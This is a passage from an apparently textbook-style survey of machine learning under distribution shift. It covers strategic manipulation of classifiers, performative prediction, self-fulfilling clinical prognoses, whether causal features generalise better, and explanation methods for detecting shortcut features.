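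The theorem is about a method that works in every case, so a designer can still get a particular score right through an experiment, background knowledge or luck. Relying on common sense is risky. Miller, Milli and Hardt cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't make them more productive, even though it seems plausible that it would.

A score can reward improvement without being based on causes. An exam mark is an effect of knowledge, and altering the mark doesn't increase a student's knowledge. But if studying is the easiest way to get a better mark, students will study. Miller, Milli and Hardt give a mathematical version, in which changing a cause and its effect together is easier than changing the effect alone. To predict how people will respond to a score, a designer therefore needs to know how difficult each possible response would be for them, as well as what it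 would cause.

### Paying people to game a score

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured how hard it is for people to change the behaviour a model uses to make predictions. They ran a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, where lenders often use phone data to assess borrowers. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks, the researchers paid them to change a single behaviour, such as sending more texts. Outgoing communications were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. In other weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. The researchers varied how much participants knew about the rule the app used.

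Disclosing the rule reduced the predictive performance of standard models by 23% on average. Björkegren and colleagues also built a model that anticipates manipulation. It chooses the weights β that minimise

E[(y − β₀ − β · (x + C⁻¹β))²]

where x is a person's normal behaviour and C contains the costs of changing it. The term C⁻¹β is the change the researchers expect once people know the weights. A large weight on a cheap behaviour would lead to a large change, so the method tends to avoid such weights. For this model, disclosure reduced performance by only about 8%.

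This is good evidence that transparency makes gaming worse, and that a model designed for transparency can withstand much of it. But some of the models predicted poorly even without gaming. Simple rules using three behaviours explained about 62% of the variation in people's overall phone activity but only about 2% of the variation in their incomes. The payments were also small compared with a loan.

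The experiment also limits the claim that a feature remains predictive under gaming only if changing it changes the outcome. The claim applies only when the reward justifies the effort or money needed to change the feature. Otherwise, a behaviour with no effect on the outcome can remain a good predictor.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) notes that people still try to improve their chances when a decision rule is kept secret, for instance by retaking a test or opening new accounts. Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Feature Selection*, show that excluding features only because they are easy to manipulate usually gives worse results than also considering the other features and how strongly the model shrinks their weights. Methods that account for manipulation often assume that people respond rationally, but *Beyond Rational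 Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that real manipulation differs substantially from this assumption.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a framework that covers both gaming and decisions that change outcomes. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it is supposed to predict. D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ, and the performative risk is the model's expected error on that distribution:

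PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Choosing a model's parameters θ is an intervention, so the performative risk PR(θ), the model's expected loss on the data that results from deploying it, belongs on the second rung of Pearl's causal hierarchy. A held-out test set therefore can't be relied on to estimate it.

A model is performatively stable if, on the distribution it brings about, no other model has a lower error. Retraining it on the new data would therefore return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's error on the distribution that the model itself brings about.

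A numerical version of an example from the paper shows the difference. A bank has two equally large groups of borrowers. If it charged everyone the same interest rate, 70% of group A and 30% of group B would miss a payment. Instead it charges more when it predicts a higher risk, and higher interest makes missed payments more likely. The true risk rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points the predicted risk is above 50%, and falls by 2 for every 10 points it is below.

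A model trained on the original data predicts 70% for group A, which raises the true figure to 74%. The bank retrains and predicts 74%, and the true figure becomes 74.8%. Further retraining converges on 75%.

| Model | Predicted risk, A and B | True risk, A and B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original data | 70%, 30% | 74%, 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75%, 25% | 75%, 25% | 0.188 |
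| Optimal | 83%, 17% | 77%, 23% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right, yet the optimal model has a lower error. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the groups, which pushes their outcomes further apart and makes them easier to predict. It is optimal only in terms of prediction error, and it is the worst of the three models for group A.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a stable model if the error function is well behaved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the distribution. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining does converge, but on the model with the highest performative risk. Agreement between predictions and outcomes is therefore weak evidence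 that a model is useful. A student who is told that a model predicts they will fail an exam may stop studying and then fail.

### Accurate models that harm patients

Medical predictions can come true for the same reason. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical clinic that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, the clinic decides to use a model to predict survival and treat only patients with a good predicted chance of living six more months. The model bases its predictions on how fast the tumour grows, and patients with slow-growing tumours live longer. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the clinic withholds it from the patients it would help most.

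Suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive with treatment and 20% without. The new policy reduces overall survival from 50% to 40%. But the model's AUC, counting ties as half, rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart, so the clinic could easily mistake the policy for a success.

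If the clinic retrains on the new data, the model will predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. That prediction will be correct, and the clinic will keep withholding treatment. The model will then be stable, in Perdomo and colleagues' terms, but the data will no longer include treated patients with fast-growing tumours, whose outcomes could reveal the clinic's mistake.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues support their argument with proofs and simulations rather than patient records. In some simulated cases, a harmful policy raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even though the treatment helped patients on average. The proofs assume a single binary feature and a clinic that previously treated either everyone or no one, but doctors do use predictions to guide treatment. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from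 treatment that doctors expect to be futile. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with machines that oxygenate blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses them to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, it may not notice when better technology would have saved some of those patients.

### When predictions change decisions

These feedback loops require somebody to act on the predictions, and field experiments show that how much people do so varies greatly. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 with each application. The researchers randomly chose which of two similarly accurate models supplied it, and the models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. Receiving the more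 favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially.

The experiment compared two scores, so it can't show whether having a score at all affected admissions. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and other information that the models lacked. Emergency dispatchers relied on a model much more in the trial described in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*. When they could see the risk scores, they prioritised the patient with the highest score in 80.9% of cases, compared with 54.0% when they couldn't.

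Reliance on a model can also change over time. Lee, Alvero and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores but used the scores less as the years passed. The strength of the feedback loop may therefore vary between institutions and from year to year.

### Why monitoring accuracy can mislead

Hospitals and regulators often plan to monitor a model's accuracy after deployment and to update or withdraw the model if accuracy falls. This monitoring would miss the harm in the radiotherapy example, and it can also lead a hospital to withdraw a model that helps patients. Suppose 30% of the patients a model labels high-risk have heart attacks, compared with 10% of those it labels low-risk. Doctors then start giving the high-risk patients a preventive drug, which halves their risk to 15%. The model now looks less accurate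 because the drug has prevented half the heart attacks the model predicted in that group.

| Use of the model | Outcome before and after | AUC before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding radiotherapy when the prognosis is poor | Survival falls from 50% to 40% | Rises from 0.60 to 0.71 |
| Giving a preventive drug when the risk is high | Heart attacks fall from 20% to 12.5% | Falls from 0.66 to 0.56 |

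*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports the same effect in a simulation that added successful treatments to data from a real hospital model. The model's measured AUC dropped significantly, although its ability to predict what would have happened without the extra treatment had not changed.

Calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, is more informative in these two examples. The radiotherapy model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive. The heart-attack model predicts that 30% of high-risk patients will have a heart attack, but only 15% do. If nothing else has changed, the first gap suggests harm and the second suggests benefit. Retraining the models removes both gaps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before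 and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes, either because it left treatment unchanged or because it changed treatment only for patients whom the treatment didn't affect.

Comparing patients' outcomes before and after deployment is more direct, but other things may change at the same time. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* lists a study at the University of California San Diego in which in-hospital sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points after a model was introduced. The study had no separate control group, so a general improvement in care could explain some or all of the fall.

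One way to measure a model's accuracy properly is to withhold its predictions, or the treatment they lead to, from a random group of patients. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, show that the untreated group in a randomised trial gives an unbiased estimate of how well a model predicts outcomes without treatment. Simply averaging in the results for treated patients can lead a hospital to choose the worse of two models. Their formula implies that such averaging underrates a model that gives high scores to the patients whom treatment helps most, because treatment prevents many of the outcomes the model predicted.

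Ansari and colleagues object that once doctors rely on a model's predictions, withholding them indefinitely may put patients at risk. They propose estimating the treatment's effect and correcting the accuracy figures for it. This worked well in simulations but, like the back-door adjustment, depends on the untestable assumption that no confounder is missing.

Even a perfect estimate of accuracy would not show whether using the model helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly giving some doctors access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. Such a trial would have revealed the harm in the radiotherapy example, because patients whose doctors had the model would have died sooner.

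## Do models built on causes transfer better?

Features that cause the outcome remain more reliable when people game a model, and some researchers expect the same under other kinds of distribution shift. They reason that a cause acts through a mechanism, such as an infection or an eligibility rule, and that mechanisms often stay the same when the population, place or measuring equipment changes. A model that uses only causes should then keep working where a model that uses every association fails. Mathematical proofs support this under certain assumptions. In the largest test on real data, however, models restricted to causes did worse in new settings than models that used all the features.

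### The guarantee

Suppose that a model predicts an outcome Y from features X, and that the features include every direct cause of Y. Suppose also that a new setting differs from the training data only because something has intervened on the features, so the mechanism that produces Y from its causes is unchanged. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, give the standard result for this situation:

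θ_causal = arg min_θ sup_Q E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))]

As before, θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ for the penalty. Q ranges over all the distributions that interventions on the features could produce. For each θ, the supremum is the model's error in the worst of those distributions. This worst-case error is smallest at θ_causal, the parameters of the mechanism. A model that uses only the direct causes, with the weights they have in the mechanism, is therefore the safest choice if any intervention on the features is possible.

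Only a model that follows the same rule as the mechanism producing Y has a limit on its error, because an intervention can set a feature to any value. If a model relies even slightly on a feature that isn't a cause of Y, an intervention can move that feature far enough to make the error arbitrarily large without affecting Y. The error can also grow without limit if the model gives a cause the wrong weight.

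Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove a similar theorem for invariant sets, which are sets of features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every setting. A model based on such a set is called an invariant predictor. The direct causes form an invariant set as long as nobody intervenes on the outcome. Researchers can check for invariance across their training settings, but they have to assume it holds in a setting they have no data from. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that nobody can prove anything useful about new settings without an untestable assumption like this one.

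### How large a shift has to be

Let X₁ be a cause of a disease, Y its severity and X₂ a test result that depends on the severity:

Y = X₁ + e  
X₂ = Y + n

X₁, e and n are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A model that uses only the cause predicts Y as X₁, so its error is e and its mean squared error is 1. The best model with both features predicts Y as (X₁ + X₂)/2, so its error is (e − n)/2 and its mean squared error is 0.5. Adding the test result halves the mean squared error because the result contains information about e that X₁ does not.

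Now suppose a new clinic uses a less precise test, so that the variance of n is v instead of 1. The causes-only model still has an error of 1, and the model with both features has an error of (1 + v)/4. Causes win only when v exceeds 3, that is, when the noise in the test has more than tripled. Other changes have different effects:

| Change in the new setting | Error of X₁ alone | Error of (X₁ + X₂)/2 |
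|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| The variance of n rises to 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The variance of n rises to 9 | 1 | 2.5 |
| The clinic records X₂ as 0 for everybody | 1 | 1.25 |
| X₁ no longer affects Y | 2 | 0.75 |
| An unmeasured cause raises Y by 2 | 5 | 1.5 |

The last two changes break the theorem's assumptions because they alter how Y is generated. Both models get worse, but the causes-only model's error rises four times as much. The test result reflects the patient's actual severity, whatever produced it, whereas X₁ does not reflect the change.

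*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses an example with the same structure but much more noise in X₁ and Y. When the noise variances are 10, the best model gives X₂ a weight of 10/11 and X₁ only 1/11, so ordinary training would produce a model that relies almost entirely on the effect. But only the rule that uses X₁ alone has a finite worst-case error, because some setting might fix X₂ at an extreme value such as a million.

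A developer may care more about typical settings than about the worst one. If X₂ = γY + n, where the effect strength γ varies between settings with mean 1 and standard deviation s, the average error of (X₁ + X₂)/2 is 0.5 + s²/2, so X₁ alone does better on average only if s exceeds 1. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove more generally that if γ averages zero across settings, the invariant predictor does at least as well on average as a model trained on all the data together. If the average is not zero, this holds only when the settings differ enough.

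### Finding features that stay reliable

Developers often don't know which features are causes. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced invariant causal prediction, a method for finding them with data from several settings. It tests every set of features, keeps those whose relation to the outcome looks the same in all the settings, and returns the features common to all the sets it kept. With high probability these are direct causes, provided that no setting involves an intervention on the outcome or a hidden confounder. The method may also return nothing, as it does when clinics differ only in the precision of their tests. X₁ then passes, but so does the empty set, because the distribution of Y is the same in every clinic. If the distribution of X₁ also varies between clinics, X₁ is the only set that passes.

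Invariant risk minimisation, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, is meant for inputs such as images, where no single pixel is a cause. It looks for a way of representing the input such that one and the same final predictor is best in every training setting. In practice, it minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

where Φ is the model, Rᵉ is its error in setting e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is positive if multiplying the model's output by some other number than 1 would reduce the error in that setting. In the example, the output of (X₁ + X₂)/2 needs no rescaling when v is 1, but should shrink to 43% of its size when v is 9, so the method would penalise this model. As *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes, the main proof that the result carries over to unseen settings covers only linear models and requires sufficiently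 diverse training settings.

The theory of transportability describes when a quantity in a new setting can be calculated from data collected elsewhere. Researchers draw a causal diagram and mark the variables whose mechanisms may differ between the settings. If a set of features blocks every path between the marks and the outcome, a predictor based on those features can be used unchanged in the new setting. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) describes invariant predictors as a special case of transportability. Medical researchers use the term more loosely, to mean that a model still performs well in a separate population, such as when a model developed on hospital patients is used in general practice. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and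 colleagues, 2024) reports that developers of clinical models rarely use methods based on causal diagrams.

### Sixteen tests on real data

Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal features help in practice. They collected 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data for each task came from several domains, such as different groups of people, so a model could train in some domains and face its test in another. For each task, they used published research and expert advice to sort the features:

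- A feature is causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it.
- The arguably causal features include these, plus features that affect the outcome but may also be affected by it, and features that plausibly affect it.
- A feature is anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue.

For diabetes, the causal features included education and past smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis may lead people to change their habits, and insulin treatment may make them gain weight. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

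They trained about 42,000 models for the main results. The algorithms included boosted decision trees, several kinds of neural network, methods designed to withstand distribution shift, and causal methods such as invariant risk minimisation. For each algorithm and set of features, they chose the version that was most accurate on validation data from the training domains.

In all 16 tasks, the models that used all the features had the highest accuracy, both in the training domains and in the new domain, allowing for statistical error. Models that used the arguably causal features came second, and those that used only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome for everybody.

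Using only causal features didn't make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less between domains for models with all the features than for models with only the causal ones. The causal models had the smaller drop in just one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and only because they gave everybody the same prediction, which made them hardly useful to begin with.

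Five tasks had features that Nastl and Hardt considered anti-causal. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two tasks they predicted extremely badly in the new domain. Yet in all five tasks, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. In the worked example, X₂ likewise makes X₁ more useful by supplying the information X₁ lacks.

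None of the causal algorithms improved on standard algorithms that used the arguably causal features in the eight tasks with enough training domains to run them. Invariant causal prediction returned no features in five of the six tasks where the researchers tried it. An older algorithm for discovering causes listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly a result.

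Sorting features by hand can also lead to mistakes, so Nastl and Hardt tried removing or adding one feature at a time and sampled 500 random sets of features for each task. They found exceptions in only one task, predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. Models did better in the new domain without the feature for the skill being tested, such as rounding. But that skill clearly affects whether a pupil gets the answer right, so the result isn't evidence that causal features transfer better.

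These results fit an earlier finding about images. Nastl and Hardt recount that in 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many methods for generalising to new domains, including invariant risk minimisation, and found that none systematically beat ordinary training. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, report that such methods still don't win consistently. They attribute this to the methods' reliance on proofs that assume many diverse training domains, which developers seldom have. They do report a large improvement over ordinary training from combining several models or averaging a model's weights over the course of training, neither of which involves identifying causes.

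### What the comparison leaves open

Nastl and Hardt write that their findings "don't contradict the theory". The theorem assumes that the features include every direct cause, that the mechanism stays the same, and that the features may change by any amount. Nastl and Hardt conclude that data like theirs are unlikely to meet these assumptions.

The first assumption clearly fails for the stricter list of causes. In the hospital mortality task, Nastl and Hardt classified 5 of 7,491 features as causal and 1,445 as arguably causal. A patient's risk of death surely has more than five measurable causes, so this comparison mostly shows how leaving causes out hurts prediction.

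Later results suggest that this drawback accounts for most of the difference. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) ran five algorithms on some of the same tasks with the same lists of features. The table gives the average accuracy in new domains. Group DRO minimises error on the group where the model does worst, and VREx penalises differences in error between training domains.

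| Algorithm | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

With XGBoost, the most accurate algorithm, moving from the strict list to the broader one added 6.8 percentage points, and including all the remaining features added only another 0.3. Three of the other algorithms did slightly better without those remaining features. Reddy and colleagues averaged over five random settings of each algorithm, whereas Nastl and Hardt searched for good settings, so Nastl and Hardt's results are a better guide to what a careful developer would get. Still, the evidence against discarding possible causes is much stronger than the evidence that features with no causal influence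 add much.

### When the mechanism itself changes

Another explanation is that causal relations vary between places more than the theorem allows. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists generally expect this. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California. A model that relied on class size in Tennessee would be using a real cause, but its predictions would be off in California.

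Reddy and colleagues attribute the results to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between domains. In the food stamps task, a state's economic policies might affect both household income and whether a household gets food stamps. If these policies are missing from the data, the relation between income and food stamps will differ between states, even if income has the same effect everywhere. Features that don't affect the outcome may then help predict it by indicating what the policies are.

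In their simulation, Y rises with X within every domain, but a hidden confounder makes domains with a high X have a low Y. A model trained on all the domains together therefore learns that Y falls as X rises, and invariant risk minimisation makes the same mistake. Adding a feature that reflects the confounder largely corrects the error. The last row of the earlier table is a simpler example of the same advantage, since X₂ reveals part of the change that an unmeasured cause has made to Y.

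This explanation is plausible, but the evidence that it applies to the real tasks is indirect. Reddy and colleagues found that the features, the outcomes and the relation between them all differ across domains, as they would if there were a hidden confounder. But a change in the mechanism could also produce all these differences. The researchers asked the language model GPT-4o for a list of possible confounders, which included the states' policies, but they didn't measure those policies.

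### Using a few labelled examples

A developer who has some labelled data from the new setting can use it to choose a model's features, instead of deciding in advance between causes and all features. The developer lists sets of features that might be invariant, trains one model on each set using plentiful old data, and compares the models on the few new examples. Kostin and colleagues study how many new examples this method needs when the models are linear.

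The answer depends on the margins, meaning how much larger each model's error in the new setting is than that of the best model on the list. Kostin and colleagues prove that their procedure can exploit the list if the margins are larger than about

log|I| / n

where |I| is the number of sets on the list and n is the number of labelled examples from the new setting. The old data must also be plentiful, and n must be at least roughly the number of features. They prove a matching limit for a list of two models. If the margin is smaller than about 1/n, no algorithm can reliably benefit from the better one.

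In the linear models studied, a shift of size t adds an error proportional to t² to models that aren't invariant and none to those that are, so large shifts make it easier to choose between them. In one example, a disease has two causes and two symptoms. The shift moves both causes and one symptom by t, while the other symptom stays reliable.

| Features | Error in the new setting | With t = 1 | With t = 3 |
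|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and the reliable symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

Using all four features is best until t reaches about 1.2. After that, the causes plus the reliable symptom work best, and the causes alone are never best. Looking for stable features can therefore lead to a different model than looking for causes, even when a developer knows the whole causal diagram.

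Causal knowledge helps here by shortening the list. Cutting it from 512 sets to 2 reduces the margin needed, or the number of new examples needed for the same margin, to a ninth by the formula. In simulations of the four-feature example, a shorter list helped most at medium shifts. At large shifts, eight or even four labelled examples were enough to reject the bad models from a list of every possible set, so the procedure needed no causal knowledge there.

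The researchers also applied the procedure to measurements from a physical light tunnel and to the activity of ten genes. In the gene data, hidden confounding was so common that no set of features passed the test of invariant causal prediction, so they used all 512 possible sets, as they would with no causal knowledge.

### Whether the benchmarks test the theory

In the worked example, a causes-only model predicts better only after the noise in the test has more than tripled. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, causal features also do better only under a strong shift. How to interpret the results on the 16 tasks therefore depends heavily on whether those tasks contain such shifts.

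In many of the tasks, the outcome probably affects other features in much the same way across domains. For example, the diabetes task trains and tests on people of different races. The groups may differ in income, diet and how common diabetes is, but diabetes presumably raises blood pressure in much the same way in all of them. Blood pressure then remains informative, and a model that ignores it loses accuracy without transferring better. Nastl and Hardt suggest a similar explanation. If domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same features have the same risk everywhere, then the best model that uses all the features in one domain is also the best in the others.

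Reddy and colleagues tried to measure the shifts with mutual information, which is zero when two variables are unrelated and grows as one reveals more about the other. For food stamps, they put the concept shift, the change in the relation between features and outcome, at 2.12. That can't be right, because information about a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 1 bit. Their measures should also satisfy an identity:

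covariate shift + concept shift = label shift + conditional covariate shift

Conditional covariate shift is the change in the features among people with the same outcome. The left side is 2.23 and the right side is 0.16. If the other three estimates are correct, the concept shift is only about 0.05. The same calculation gives a concept shift of 0.42 for a task about public health insurance, so the tasks seem to differ widely, and we can learn little about large shifts from an average over them.

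A direct test of the theory would use data from before and after a known change to a feature that isn't a cause, for example when a hospital starts ordering a blood test for all its patients instead of only the sickest. The disease would have to stay the same, and the researchers would measure and report how much the relation between the test and the disease had changed. They could then check whether models built on causes start to perform better at about the size of shift that the theory predicts.

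Nastl and Hardt cite earlier research suggesting that causal methods may help with two medical tasks. These are predicting hospital deaths when the hospital's information system changes and predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital. The asthma pattern described earlier shows why they may help with pneumonia, since asthma is associated with fewer deaths only where asthmatics get intensive care. Nastl and Hardt also cite promising results on photographs of wild animals.

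They argue that those who recommend causal methods must now provide real datasets where these methods succeed. This is reasonable advice for a developer who expects ordinary differences between regions or groups, because using all the features is the better default in that case. It is less reassuring for a developer who expects one particular feature to stop predicting the outcome, as happened when X-ray models relied on signs of which hospital had taken the image. That developer could drop the feature without restricting the model to causes.

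### Transfer without causes

Causality and transferability are therefore separate properties of a model. Adding anti-causal features such as high blood pressure made the diabetes models more accurate in the new domain, but lowering a patient's blood pressure would not cure diabetes. A model can stay accurate in ten hospitals by relying on effects of the disease, or on features that share a cause with it, if these relations are similar in all ten, so good performance in new places is not evidence that changing the features would change the outcome.

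A successful experiment does not show that a model will transfer. The Tennessee class-size trial showed that smaller classes raised test scores there, but not that the effect would be as large in California.

Some features that aren't causes transfer much better than others. High blood pressure and the surgical ink mentioned earlier are each associated with a disease without causing it, but only the blood pressure reading is likely to be available when a new clinic makes a diagnosis.

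## Can explanations expose a shortcut before deployment?

Dropping an unreliable feature is easy once a developer has identified it. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal which feature is unreliable, so researchers have tried to find shortcuts with feature attribution and other post hoc explanations. They have found some real shortcuts this way, including one that went unnoticed for years. But in the most careful test, people who didn't know what to look for mostly failed to reject models that relied on a shortcut.

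### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a feature attribution method that works with any classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, for example by hiding parts of a picture, and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to these outputs, and the weights show which parts of the input mattered most.

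The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether such explanations help people notice a shortcut. They used 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, with snow behind every wolf and none of the huskies. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, two of which were wrong (a husky on snow and a wolf without snow). They answered questions about the classifier, saw the same pictures with LIME explanations, and answered the questions again.

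| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of it. The two mistakes were also a strong hint, and nearly half the students had thought of snow before seeing any explanation.

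A second experiment used a naturally occurring shortcut. A classifier that sorted online posts into atheism and Christianity relied partly on message headers and authors' names. It was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts, compared with 88.6% for a version trained after the researchers removed many of these features. But on web pages about the two subjects, the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned version 69.0%. Online workers without expertise in machine learning compared explanations from both classifiers and usually picked the one that did better on the web pages.

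Other workers improved the worse classifier by marking words in its explanations for deletion. Three rounds took less than 11 minutes, and the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same posts without noticing the problem, so the explanations probably helped.

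### A tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a shortcut that nobody had planted. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language.) They compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier, called a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. The two classifiers recognised horses about equally well, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%.

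The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model and divides its output among the pixels. The neural network's highest-scoring pixels were on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's were often in the lower left corner, on a copyright tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs.

When the researchers then removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network. The map had only suggested that the older classifier used the tag, but these interventions on its input confirmed it.

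According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC competition missed the tags for many years. The tags were visible, but few people search thousands of photographs for irrelevant details. Maps make the search easier if the shortcut is common. If a fifth of horse photographs have a tag, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten randomly chosen maps will come from a tagged photograph. If only 1% have one, the chance is about 10%.

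Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar maps automatically to avoid relying on a small sample. The older classifier's maps for horses formed four groups. One focused on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on tags, with upright and wide photographs in separate groups. The same procedure showed that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the pictures square, which was usually plain blue in aeroplane photographs. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the network's maps by hand.

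Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found similar shortcuts in models that learn without labels for a particular task. Developers often build many classifiers on one such model, which may all inherit its shortcuts. In one case, the researchers built a classifier for COVID-19 X-rays on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. An explanation method for pairs of images showed that PubMedCLIP treated infected patients' X-rays as similar because of text printed on them.

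The classifier's accuracy, averaged over infected and uninfected patients, was 88.6%. It mislabelled none of the 45 test images of uninfected patients from one source, but 10 of the 25 from the other source, which had also supplied all the images of infected patients. Anyone who knew where each image came from could have found this difference by comparing error rates, but the explanation method gave a warning without that information.

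### When people do not know what to look for

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can expose shortcuts that the user doesn't already suspect. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class.

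To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they defined a spurious score. For a planted signal and the class j that it accompanied in training, the score is

P(model predicts j after the signal is added | it did not predict j before)

For example, suppose the researchers paste the tag onto 100 untagged X-rays that a model doesn't assign to the class "pre-puberty". If the model then assigns 90 of them to that class, its score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a planted signal, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

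They then compared explanations of spurious and normal models in three ways:

- The known-signal measure takes an image with the signal and compares the spurious model's explanation with an ideal one that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure takes an image without the signal and compares the two models' explanations. If they are very similar, a user who has only such images gets no warning.
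- The false-alarm measure takes an image with the signal and compares the two models' explanations. If they are very similar, a normal model looks as if it uses the shortcut.

The table gives results for two feature attribution methods on the bone-age task. Adebayo and colleagues treat a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Signal and method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
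|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Tag, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Blur, gradient | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Blur, guided backpropagation | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

Both methods highlighted the tag when the model used it, but neither reliably highlighted the blur. Maps of normal models also partly highlighted the tag, although those models ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut until somebody removes the tag and checks whether the output changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

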